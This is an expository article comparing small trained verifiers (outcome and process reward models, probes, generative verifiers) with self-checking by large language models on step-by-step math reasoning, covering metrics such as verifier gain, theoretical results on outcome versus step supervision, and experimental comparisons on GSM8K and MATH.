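# Small trained verifiers and self-checking by large language models in step-by-step reasoning

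## What is being compared

Large language models solve multi-step problems by writing out intermediate steps before they give an answer. This practice, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, raises accuracy on mathematics and similar tasks. It also creates more chances for error, and one wrong step often makes the later ones wrong. Some developers therefore train a second model, often much smaller than the first, to judge solutions. Others ask the first model to check its own work. Trained verifiers took their present form when Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems, and trained language models to judge candidate answers to them.

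One of those problems is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes streaming services instead. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for bundling them. How much does he save? A language model produced this solution:

1. Tim pays $60 for cable.
2. Netflix costs $10.
3. The bundle costs $10 × 80% = $8.
4. He pays $10 + $8 = $18.
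5. He saves $60 − $18 = $42.

Step 3 is wrong. The bundle holds two services at $10 each, so it costs $16 after the discount, the streaming total is $26, and Tim saves $34. Steps 4 and 5 carry the error forward but add no new errors.

The generator is the model that wrote the solution. A verifier is any model that judges whether the solution, or a step in it, is correct. In self-checking, the generator judges its own solution.

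In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) ran two trained verifiers on Tim's problem. One outputs only a number, and it gave the solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The other wrote a line-by-line check, marked step 3 as incorrect, calculated the $16 and ended with "No"; its score was 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues chose the example to show what a written check can catch, so it can't be used to estimate how often either kind of verifier fails.

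### Forms of checker

The verifier that scored Tim's solution at 0.999 is a discriminative verifier, the older and simpler kind. It is a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on solutions marked correct or incorrect, that outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for correct solutions and towards 0 for incorrect ones. Checking a solution takes one pass over the text, and the output is only the score, with no reasons.

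A generative verifier is also a trained model, but it learns by ordinary next-word prediction to write a critique followed by "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". Because the critique is sampled, it can differ from one attempt to the next, so Zhang and colleagues by default sample 32 critiques of each solution and average the scores.

A probe reads the generator's internal activations instead of its text. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) attaches a probe with fewer than 10 million parameters to a generator with frozen weights. For each reasoning step, the probe reads either the generator's hidden states or its attention weights and next-word scores, and returns a probability that the step is correct. The probe in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) is simpler. It is a two-layer network that reads the last-layer state at the end of a stretch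 of reasoning and predicts whether the intermediate answer at that point is right.

A prompted judge is a general language model that has not been trained specifically to check solutions. It receives a problem and a solution and judges whether the solution is correct, sometimes with a reference solution to compare against.

The generator can also check its own work. When asked to review a finished solution, it works like a prompted judge, except that it wrote the solution. It can check unprompted too, while it is still solving the problem. This is common in reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. Their output often includes phrases like "wait" and "let me check". Unprompted checking complicates any measurement, because the generator may already have checked a solution several times before an outside verifier receives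 it.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. A verifier is often called a "reward model", a prompted judge a "critic" or "LLM-as-a-judge", and a generator a "solver" or "policy". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), groups prompted judges with trained critique-writers because both produce text. Judging whether a small verifier is worth training requires keeping the two separate.

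### Labels for answers and labels for steps

Training a verifier requires labeled examples, and the labels come in two kinds. Outcome supervision records only whether the final answer is right. Tim's solution gets a single label, "wrong", because 42 is not 34. Process supervision records whether each step is right, so steps 1 and 2 get a pass and step 3 gets a fail.

How to treat steps 4 and 5 is a matter of convention. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first major mistake and marked that step and every later one as incorrect, so each label records whether the steps so far are correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, stopped labelling at the first wrong step. Under either convention, annotators don't have to decide whether $10 + $8 = $18 is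 a correct step when the addition is right but the $8 is wrong.

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier trained with outcome supervision. A process reward model (PRM) is a verifier that scores each step. Because the first definition is about the training signal and the second is about the output, an ORM can also give a score after every step, as the one trained by Uesato and colleagues does. Its score estimates the chance that the solution will end at the right answer, whereas their PRM estimates the chance that all the steps so far are correct.

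Outcome labels are easy to produce wherever a program can compare final answers, but they also mark a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues listed such solutions as a source of false positives in their training data. The problem depends on the difficulty of the mathematics. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check model-written solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K and in 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems, so a "correct" outcome label on an Omni-MATH solution meant sound reasoning only about half the time. The solutions came from open models of 2024, and the rates for current models may well differ.

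### From step scores to a solution score

*VersaPRM* (2025) defines a process reward model (PRM) as a model that gives each step of a solution a score between 0 and 1. To rank whole solutions, we have to combine each solution's step scores into one number, commonly by multiplying them or taking the lowest.

Suppose a PRM scores five steps at 0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.96. The product is 0.35 and the minimum is 0.40, and both are low mainly because of the fourth step. The two rules can disagree on longer solutions, because the product shrinks with each step scored below 1. If a solution has forty steps, each scored at 0.98, the minimum is 0.98 but the product is 0.45. A five-step solution with four steps at 0.98 and one at 0.50 has a product of 0.46, so it ranks above the forty-step solution even though the verifier gives one of its steps only even odds of being correct.

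It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to pick from 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. Choosing by the product of the step scores gave a correct answer 78.2% of the time, and choosing by the minimum gave 77.6%. When they counted steps that annotators had marked "neutral" as wrong instead of right, the product gave 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%. They kept the product and noted its slight bias against solutions with more steps.

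Multiplying the step scores can be justified, depending on how the steps were labelled. If labelling stops at the first error, every labelled step has only correct steps before it, so each score estimates the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are. The product then estimates the probability that the whole solution is right. If each score instead estimates the chance that every step so far is correct, the last score already estimates that probability, and multiplying the scores counts the chance of an early error more than once.

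Training a PRM on labels from rollouts also changes which way of combining step scores works best. A rollout is a completion sampled from a partial solution to see whether it reaches the right answer, and a PRM trained on rollouts learns to estimate how promising a partial solution is. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that neither the product nor the minimum suits such scores, because they estimate future success and depend on one another, and reports that the last step's score does significantly better. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports the same result for a PRM trained on rollouts. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), the last step's score did poorly with PRMs trained on human step labels and much better with those trained on automatic labels.

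Another option is to average the step scores, but this can obscure an error. In the five-step example the mean is 0.85, which nearly hides the bad step. In the tests of *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the minimum remained the default because one error invalidates a proof. Taking the maximum did badly, as expected, since a good step cannot make up for a bad one elsewhere.

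### What the verdict is for

A verdict on a solution has three main uses, and they do not ask the same thing of the verifier.

A verifier can choose among samples. In best-of-N, the generator writes N solutions to the same problem and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. The natural alternative is majority voting, which also samples N solutions but takes the most common final answer and needs no verifier. If six of ten samples for Tim's problem miss the word "each", the vote returns $42. Best-of-N can still return $34 if the verifier scores at least one of the other four above all six. Uesato and colleagues combine the methods by adding up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer and choosing the answer with the largest total. Best-of-N depends only on how the verifier ranks the solutions, so a verifier that scores every solution far too high can still work if it ranks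 the correct ones highest.

A verifier can also be used to prompt a correction. The system passes the verdict, perhaps with a critique, back to the generator, which tries again. For this use, the verifier has to reject wrong solutions and accept correct ones, and ranking them is of little help. A false alarm makes the generator revise a solution that was already correct. It also helps a good deal if the verifier can identify the step that contains the error.

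The last use is rewarding the generator during training. Reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to produce solutions that score well. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) compares rewards from an ORM with the average, product, maximum and minimum of a PRM's step scores. This use is the most demanding because the generator changes in response to the score. Pan and colleagues point out that the generator drifts towards solutions unlike any in the verifier's training data, so the verifier has to extrapolate.

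First-error F1, a measure from Zheng and colleagues, scores how well a verifier locates errors. The verifier must identify the earliest wrong step in a flawed solution, or mark a flawless solution as free of errors. F1 is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, *x*, and its accuracy on flawless ones, *y*, so F1 = 2*xy* / (*x* + *y*). A verifier that passes everything has *x* = 0 and *y* = 100%, and scores zero. One with *x* = 30% and *y* = 90% scores 45%, compared with a plain average of 60%.

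First-error F1 is a strict standard. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a solution about two people's ages goes wrong at its second step, which subtracts twenty years from ages that were already those of twenty years earlier. The generative verifier marked that step and the next three as correct, marked the sixth and last as wrong, and correctly concluded that the answer was wrong. This result counts as a success for best-of-N but as a miss under first-error F1.

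### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) proposed verifier gain to measure what a yes-or-no verdict adds to a given generator, which best-of-N accuracy and F1 don't show directly. Verifier gain is the share of accepted solutions that are correct (the verifier's precision) minus the generator's own accuracy. It uses precision because it assumes that the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution, so the final answer is always an accepted one.

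Let *a* be the generator's accuracy, *t* the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and *f* the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Correct and accepted solutions make up *at* of the total, and wrong but accepted ones (1 − *a*)*f*. Then

precision = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

and subtracting *a* gives

gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(*t* − *f*) / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

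If a verifier accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate, the factor (*t* − *f*) is zero and so is the gain. If it accepts wrong solutions at a higher rate, the gain is negative. The gain is also zero if the generator is always right or always wrong, because the factor *a*(1 − *a*) is then zero.

Here is the arithmetic for 1,000 solutions and a verifier that accepts 90% of the correct ones.

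| Generator accuracy | False acceptance rate | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Precision | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 360 | 180 | 66.7% | 26.7 |
| 40% | 70% | 360 | 420 | 46.2% | 6.2 |
| 90% | 30% | 810 | 30 | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 90% | 70% | 810 | 70 | 92.0% | 2.0 |

With the weaker generator, raising the verifier's false acceptance rate from 30% to 70% removes more than three quarters of the accuracy gain, even though the verifier still recognises nine in ten correct solutions. With the stronger generator, the gains are only 6.4 points at the 30% rate and 2.0 points at the 70% rate, because the same verifier has fewer errors to remove. It actually removes a larger share of the stronger generator's errors. At the 30% rate, errors fall from 10% to 3.6% with the stronger generator and from 60% to 33.3% with the weaker one. A small gain in a study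 with a strong generator is therefore weak evidence of a poor verifier.

Plain accuracy can be a very misleading measure of a verifier. At 90% generator accuracy, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time but has a gain of zero. The verifier in the third row is right only 88% of the time, yet it removes most of the errors.

Verifier gain also ignores how many attempts the loop needs. A verifier that accepts a tenth of the correct solutions and none of the wrong ones has perfect precision, but with a generator at 40% accuracy the loop needs 25 attempts on average to accept a solution. The formula also treats all problems as equally hard. If a generator always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones has a precision of 75% on the pooled solutions, an apparent gain of 25 points. But the loop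 gains nothing, because on the hard half it runs until the verifier accepts a wrong solution. The 25-point gain is real only if the system may decline to answer.

### Four differences that a comparison can confuse

Suppose that a PRM with 7 billion parameters catches more errors than a generator with 70 billion that reviews its own solutions. This result alone would not show that small verifiers are better than self-checking, because the two models differ in several ways. Unlike the generator, the PRM was trained for the task. It is also a tenth of the size, has different weights, and reads the solution once, while the generator may write a page of review. Any of these differences could have increased or reduced the PRM's advantage.

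One difference between a trained verifier and a model checking its own work is training for checking, which is a matter of degree. Zhang and colleagues trained both of the verifiers that judged Tim's solution. The score-only model learned from labels, while the generative one also learned from critiques written by a larger model that was given a correct solution. The generator itself could also be trained to check, which would remove this difference but leave the others.

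Verifiers are hard to compare by size alone. The probes of Ni and colleagues have fewer than 10 million parameters, while a typical process reward model (PRM) has 1.5 to 8 billion. But a probe needs the generator's activations, so it works only alongside a large model that is already running. A PRM can judge text from any source, though it needs extra memory and computation.

Verifiers also differ in how independent they are of the generator. Self-checking has no independence, because the same weights produce and check the answer. Cobbe and colleagues used separate networks for the generator and verifier, but both began as GPT-3 models and were the same size by default. If a generator drops the word "each" because of something in its training, a verifier from the same model family may drop it too. A verifier from another developer might not, though it could have been trained on much of the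 same text.

Checkers also differ in the information and computation available to them. A prompted judge that is given a reference solution has an easier task than one without, and a probe has access to signals that do not appear in the written text. The 0.999 score for Tim's solution comes from a single reading, while the 0.0015 score is an average over 32 written critiques. The same computing budget could have generated more solutions for a majority vote, with no verifier.

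## What theory says about checking and supervision

The case for verifiers often starts from the claim that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Sudoku is the standard example. To check a completed 9-by-9 grid, a program confirms that the clues are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. Finding the solution may take a long search. For grids of any size, checking time grows polynomially with the size of the grid, while solving is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also yield fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. Nobody has proved that no such method exists (the P versus NP question), but few computer scientists expect one.

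### From puzzles to prose

None of this shows that a language model can judge a written solution more easily than it can write one. The Sudoku checker is a fixed program that makes no mistakes. A language model has to carry out the same procedure word by word, and it can get a row wrong when checking just as it can when solving. In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), only the largest models tested on 4-by-4 grids gained from checking their own answers.

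A completed grid also contains everything needed to check it, but the answer "$34" to Tim's cable problem can only be checked by working the problem out again. A written solution helps by breaking the work into pieces. But to judge step 3, the verifier must notice that the services cost $10 *each*, which the generator missed. The verifier must therefore read the problem correctly, which is much of the difficulty of a word problem.

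### The generation-verification gap

Whether a model checks better than it solves is therefore something to measure. Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the rise in accuracy that comes from reweighting a generator's samples by a verifier's verdicts. Let *u* be 1 for a correct sample and 0 for a wrong one, and let *w* be the weight that the verdict gives the sample, for instance 1 to keep it and 0 to discard it. On a single problem,

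gap = E[*wu*] / E[*w*] − E[*u*] = Cov(*w*, *u*) / E[*w*],

where E is the average over the generator's samples and Cov is the covariance. The overall gap is the average over problems. On each problem it is positive exactly when the weights correlate positively with correctness among the samples that this generator produces. A judge that rejects absurd answers but can't tell $42 from $34 has a gap of zero if the generator never writes absurd answers.

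When the verifier either keeps or discards each solution, the generation-verification gap on a single problem equals verifier gain. The two measures differ across many problems because verifier gain pools all the solutions. For the earlier generator, which always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, pooling produced an apparent gain of 25 points, but the gap is zero.

Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible. Going from 60% to 80% gives a relative gap of 0.5, because 20 points is half of the possible 40. They drew 128 samples per problem from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. On GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH, almost none of the ways of asking for a verdict improved the results of small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B. When the models wrote out a justification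 and a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training.

They then paired generators with other models as verifiers. A more capable verifier widened the gap and a more capable generator narrowed it, presumably because a better generator's remaining errors are harder to spot. These results suggest that small verifiers are at a disadvantage, but they don't show how much training could make up for size, because all the verifiers were prompted models that had not been trained for checking.

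Results differ again for factual questions. On a set of trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps below one point for Qwen-2 models of every size, including a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. The two results are probably compatible, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer and a plausible wrong one, whereas a filter can choose only among the model's own answers, which may not include the right one.

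### Self-improvement as sharpening

Surprisingly, a model can improve by using its own verdicts, even though they add no outside information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as sharpening. A model's probabilities contain more information than a single sample shows, and sharpening shifts probability towards the responses that score highest on a self-reward, a measure of certainty computed from the model alone.

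Their theorems concern the simplest self-reward, the log-probability of the whole response. Suppose a generator answers Tim's problem correctly with $34 in 40% of samples, and incorrectly with $42 in 35% and $50 in 25%, and has only one way of writing each answer. Drawing many samples and keeping the most likely one raises accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%, using only the generator's own probabilities as a check. If the generator instead answers $34 in 35% of samples and $42 in 40%, the same procedure lowers accuracy from 35% to nearly zero.

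Picking the most likely next word each time may miss the most likely response. For example, the first word might be "A" with probability 60%, followed by ten equally likely continuations, or "B" with probability 40%, followed by one continuation with probability 90%. The word-by-word method starts with "A" and ends on a response with probability 6%, while the most likely response starts with "B" and has probability 36%. Huang and colleagues note that finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given response is easy. The puzzle analogy holds here, although the check is for likelihood rather than correctness.

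Self-checking improves on plain sampling if its verdicts correlate with correctness, and the generator's own probabilities may already do that. To improve on choosing the most likely response, the verdicts have to rank the samples better than those probabilities do. Majority voting is closely related to choosing the most likely response, but in effect it adds up the probabilities of all the responses that reach the same answer.

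Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that keeping the most likely of 50 sampled responses often beat choosing a response word by word. Correct solutions to MATH problems by one small model, Phi3.5-Mini, had noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones. The number of samples needed depends on coverage, here the probability that the model gives its own most likely response. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the coverage coefficient is 1,000. In the worst case, any method that only draws samples and evaluates their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Active exploration during training can avoid this limit when the set of candidate models has enough structure.

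The gains from sharpening should also run out. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own filtered solutions, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. The chance of finding at least one correct answer among many samples also fell, probably because the filtering removed some rare correct answers.

### Learning from outcomes and from steps

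A trained verifier gets outside information from its labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions, the disadvantage of using outcome labels instead of step labels is smaller than it looks. Step labels seem to carry much more information because an outcome label on a failed ten-step solution doesn't show which steps were wrong.

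Their setting is reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. A state is the situation before a step, and a policy is a rule for choosing the next step, such as a generator. Each step earns a reward. Process supervision reveals every reward, while outcome supervision reveals only the total. The method in the theorem takes *M* candidate reward models and picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals, by least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error in estimating a policy's average total reward is at most a constant times

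√(*H*³ · *C* · log(*M*/δ) / *n*),

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of solutions in the dataset and *C* measures coverage. The developer can then fill in the missing step rewards with the estimates and run any method designed for process supervision. Those methods need data in proportion to *C* too, and in the worst case no method can avoid it. Using outcome labels therefore multiplies the data requirement by at most a polynomial in *H*.

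Unlike in the sharpening results, coverage here is measured by *C*, the largest ratio between how often a new policy takes a given step in a given state and how often that step appears in the dataset. For example, suppose a solution has 20 steps with two options each, and earlier choices have no effect on later states. Each choice in the dataset was made by a coin toss, and the new policy always takes the first option. The policy takes each of its steps twice as often as it appears in the dataset, so *C* is 2. But the policy's full sequence of 20 choices appears in only about one in a million of the dataset's solutions. Earlier analyses of outcome supervision depended on this ratio of about a million for whole sequences, while the theorem depends only on the per-step ratio of 2.

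The proof has to rule out a reward model whose errors on individual steps cancel in the dataset's totals but not when a new policy combines the steps differently. For example, two openings might lead to the same state with errors of +0.3 and −0.3, and two continuations from that state might have the same pair of errors. The choice of continuation depends only on the state, so the dataset contains all four combinations, and two of them have totals that are off by 0.6. A least-squares fit would rule out such a model. At any state that is common in the dataset, the error so far must therefore be nearly the same for every opening, and the error still to come must be nearly the same for every continuation. States that are rare in the dataset can be exceptions, but the new policy reaches them at most *C* times as often as they occur in the dataset.

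The argument does not rule out one pattern of errors. If both openings are scored 0.3 too high and both continuations 0.3 too low, every total is correct and the data do not reveal the errors. These errors do no harm when the aim is to choose a policy, but they make every step score wrong. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a verifier trained on outcomes can find the first bad step.

### Rollouts and the advantage function

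Jia and colleagues also analyse step scores made from rollouts, in which a fixed policy completes partial solutions. The Q-function gives the expected final reward after a particular step if that policy completes the solution. The advantage function subtracts the expected reward before the step, so it measures how much the step changed the expected reward. If seven in ten rollouts started before Tim's step 3 reach $34, and one in ten started after it does, the step has an advantage of −0.6.

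The advantage function of any policy can provably serve as a process reward model (PRM), because a generator that maximises the sum of advantages also maximises the true reward. This sum equals the generator's expected reward minus the rollout policy's expected reward, which the generator cannot affect. Q-values lack this property. Suppose that after opening X, one continuation always succeeds and the other always fails, while after opening Y, the chance of success is 80% whatever comes next. A rollout policy that chooses at random succeeds 65% of the time. Summing its Q-values over the two steps gives 1.6 for Y but only 1.5 for X with the successful continuation, so a generator that maximises this sum chooses Y. Summing advantages gives 0.15 for Y and 0.35 for X with the successful continuation, so the generator chooses the path that always succeeds.

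| Path | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then the good continuation | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.50 = 0.35 | 100% |
| X, then the bad continuation | 0.5 + 0.0 = 0.5 | −0.15 − 0.50 = −0.65 | 0% |
| Y, then either continuation | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0.00 = 0.15 | 80% |

A generator that maximises the sum of Q-values picks Y and gives up a sure success. It would pick X if it maximised advantages instead. In the case Jia and colleagues construct for their proof, using Q-values loses at least a third of the maximum reward.

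The advantages along a solution add up to the last step's Q-value minus the expected reward at the start. That expected reward is the same for every solution to a problem, so ranking finished solutions by the sum of their advantages is the same as ranking them by the last step's Q-value. This fits the finding of *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the last step's score works best for PRMs trained on rollouts.

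### Limits of the equivalence

A polynomial bound can still require a lot of data. This one contains *H*³, so going from ten steps to twenty multiplies the amount of data needed for the guarantee by eight. Because the bound is an upper limit, the amount needed in practice may be far less, and the bound doesn't establish whether outcome labels need twice as many solutions or a thousand times as many. The theorem also assumes that one of the candidate reward models is exactly right and that training finds the best fit, neither of which is guaranteed with neural networks.

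Text is a harder case than the 20-step example. When a language model chooses one token at a time, the state is everything written so far, so two different solutions never share a state. The argument about openings and continuations then doesn't apply, and *C* grows to the whole-sequence ratio, which was a million in the example. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for the token-level setting. Outcome labels are still no worse than step labels in the sense of the theorem, but the guarantee may be useless for both. It would be more useful if a verifier treated many texts as equivalent, such as all those that have correctly reached a streaming total of $26.

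The theorem also does not cover problems unlike the training data. If a new generator takes steps that the dataset never contains, *C* is infinite. A follow-up by Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studies a learner that gathers its own data. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when a single data distribution would cover all the policies under consideration. Without such coverage, the equivalence can fail. In a two-step problem that the paper constructs, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters under outcome feedback, but with the square of that number under step feedback.

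For mathematical reasoning, the theorem's most important omission is that wrong steps can lead to right answers. The theorem defines the outcome as the sum of the step rewards, so outcome labels and step labels describe the same goal. In practice the goals differ, because a final-answer check can accept a solution that an annotator would reject for a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in about half of the correct-answer solutions to Olympiad-level problems, and no number of outcome labels will teach a verifier to reject those solutions. The advantage function has the same limitation, since an invalid step that leads to the right answer can have a positive advantage.

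Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from the algorithms rather than a statistical barrier. This is a reasonable reading when coverage is good and correct answers imply correct steps. Otherwise, step labels may work better simply because they contain information that outcome labels lack.

### The ceiling on resampling

Even a good verifier limits what extra sampling can achieve. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) considers a system that draws solutions until the verifier accepts one. However many it draws, its final accuracy cannot exceed the share of accepted solutions that are correct. For a single problem, this share is given by the precision formula behind verifier gain, which does not include the number of samples.

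If a generator solves a problem 10% of the time, and its verifier accepts every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones, accuracy cannot exceed 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 69%, however many solutions are sampled. A stronger generator that is right 80% of the time in one attempt will always beat this pair. Halving the false acceptance rate to 2.5% raises the limit to 82%.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on code, using the HumanEval benchmark's unit tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set of hidden tests as the truth. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the unit tests but failed the hidden ones, and several could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. This is partly because a model that writes fewer correct programs has a lower accuracy ceiling even at the same false acceptance rate. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that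 weaker models also write more fragile programs.

They then gave each correct program a score of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty of 4. Under this scoring, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The models solve easy problems within a few tries, so later attempts go to harder problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero attempts. Humans wrote the tests used to check the programs, and these tests never rejected a correct solution, so the exact numbers may not carry over to language-model verifiers.

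The ceiling applies to accept-or-reject verdicts, but best-of-N has a similar one. As N grows, the chosen solution tends to have the highest score the verifier ever gives, so accuracy approaches the proportion of correct solutions among those with that score. If the verifier gives its top score to a persistent kind of error, it will eventually select a solution with that error.

Extra checks can raise the ceiling, which extra samples cannot, if the checks' errors are independent. In the example, requiring two independent acceptances would cut false acceptance from 5% to 0.25% and raise the ceiling to 98%. If both checks accept the same wrong solutions, the ceiling stays at 69%. Song and colleagues found some independence even between two checks by the same model. For Qwen-2 1.5B, filtering by the probability of the word "Correct" gave a gap of 5.3 points, filtering by written scores gave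 2.8, and keeping only solutions that passed both gave 7.7. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the gaps were 2.4, 2.1 and 3.1 points.

### Predictions for experiments

If sharpening explains most of the benefit of self-checking, self-checking should do little better than majority voting over the same number of samples. It should beat majority voting mainly on problems where the most common answer is wrong but the generator, when asked to judge, ranks a rarer, correct answer higher. An outside verifier doesn't depend on the generator's ranking, so its advantage should be largest on the same problems, provided it doesn't share the generator's mistakes.

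The gap between process and outcome supervision should shrink as labelled data grows, as long as the test problems resemble the training problems and right answers usually come from right reasoning. It should persist on harder mathematics, where right answers are less reliable evidence of right reasoning, and on tests that require finding the first wrong step. A study that measures only best-of-N accuracy on easy problems could find the two kinds of supervision equal and miss a large difference in error detection.

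With resampling, accuracy should level off at a limit set by how often the verifier accepts wrong solutions. A second verifier should raise that limit only to the extent that it rejects wrong solutions that the first accepts. A verifier's size matters only indirectly, through what it can learn and which errors it makes. A small trained verifier that rarely accepts a particular generator's mistakes should therefore beat a much larger model that accepts them, but it should lose that advantage when the generator starts making new kinds of mistakes.

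## Controlled comparisons of process and outcome supervision

The two studies that compare step labels with outcome labels most directly reached different conclusions. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found almost no difference on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for step labels on the competition problems of MATH. The difficulty of the problems may explain the different results, but the studies also differ in how many labels they used, how many solutions they sampled and how they trained their verifiers.

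### Grade-school arithmetic

Uesato and colleagues built every generator and verifier from one base model with 70 billion parameters. They report final-answer error, the share of the 1,319 test problems that a system gets wrong, and trace error, the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Human annotators estimated trace error from 200 right-answer solutions per system. In one example, the question is how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The solution correctly finds six masks a day, then claims that there are "2 days in a day", but still ends on the right answer, 12.

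"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" trained generators in two ways. One learned to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because the training data includes every step. The other started with only five worked examples, then repeatedly sampled its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. At test time, each generator wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the system chose the final answer either by majority vote or by the highest total verifier score.

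| Generator learned from | Chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |

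The low end of each range counts an error only if both annotators reported it, and the high end counts it if either did.

Compared with majority voting, both verifiers cut final-answer error by about a third and trace error by more than half. They differed from each other by only 0.7 points in final-answer error, or nine of 1,319 problems, and by 0.9 points in trace error, or about two of 200 annotated solutions. The trace annotations were also not very reliable. Annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether a solution with the right answer was free of mistakes, but most of these solutions were, so high agreement was likely even by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34. These results don't establish which verifier was better at selecting sound reasoning.

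The generator's training had a much larger effect on trace error. When an ORM chose the solutions, trace error was 4.4% for the generator that imitated human solutions and 12.4% for the one that learned from final answers. When Uesato and colleagues retrained the second generator on the solutions that the ORM scored highest, instead of on every solution with a right answer, its trace error fell to 5.5%. They also trained the generator that imitated human solutions further, using each verifier as the source of reward. Final-answer error was 12.7% with the ORM and 12.9% with the PRM, and trace error was 3.4% and 3.8%, again with no real difference.

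The ORM was trained on 96 samples per problem, or up to about 680,000 solutions. For the PRM, annotators labelled only 1,560 solutions, covering 530 problems and 9,856 steps, all from problems that the majority vote got wrong. Because this dataset was so small, the PRM started from the ORM's weights. The study therefore compares a verifier trained on a very large number of outcome labels with the same verifier after a little more training on step labels. The extra training added little, but this result doesn't show how a verifier trained only on step labels would have done.

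The ORM and the PRM were about equally useful for deciding which problems to decline. When the system abstained on the 30% of problems whose chosen solutions scored lowest, error on the rest fell about fivefold with either verifier, from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM. Neither verifier transferred well to harder problems. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, error was 67.6% with majority voting, 65.4% with the ORM and 67.7% with the PRM.

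### Step checking learned from final answers

The study's most surprising result is that the ORM agreed more often with step labels, which it never saw in training, than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Its training gave every step in a solution the same outcome label. Uesato and colleagues compared its scores with both kinds of label on a validation set of 162 annotated solutions. Averaged over steps, the ORM agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels 77% of the time.

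Some of this would happen with any sensible verifier. In the solution to Tim's cable problem, steps 1 and 2 are correct, but the outcome label marks them as wrong because the final answer, $42, is wrong. A verifier given only those two steps has no information about the error in step 3. If it gives them high scores, its scores match the step labels but not the outcome labels.

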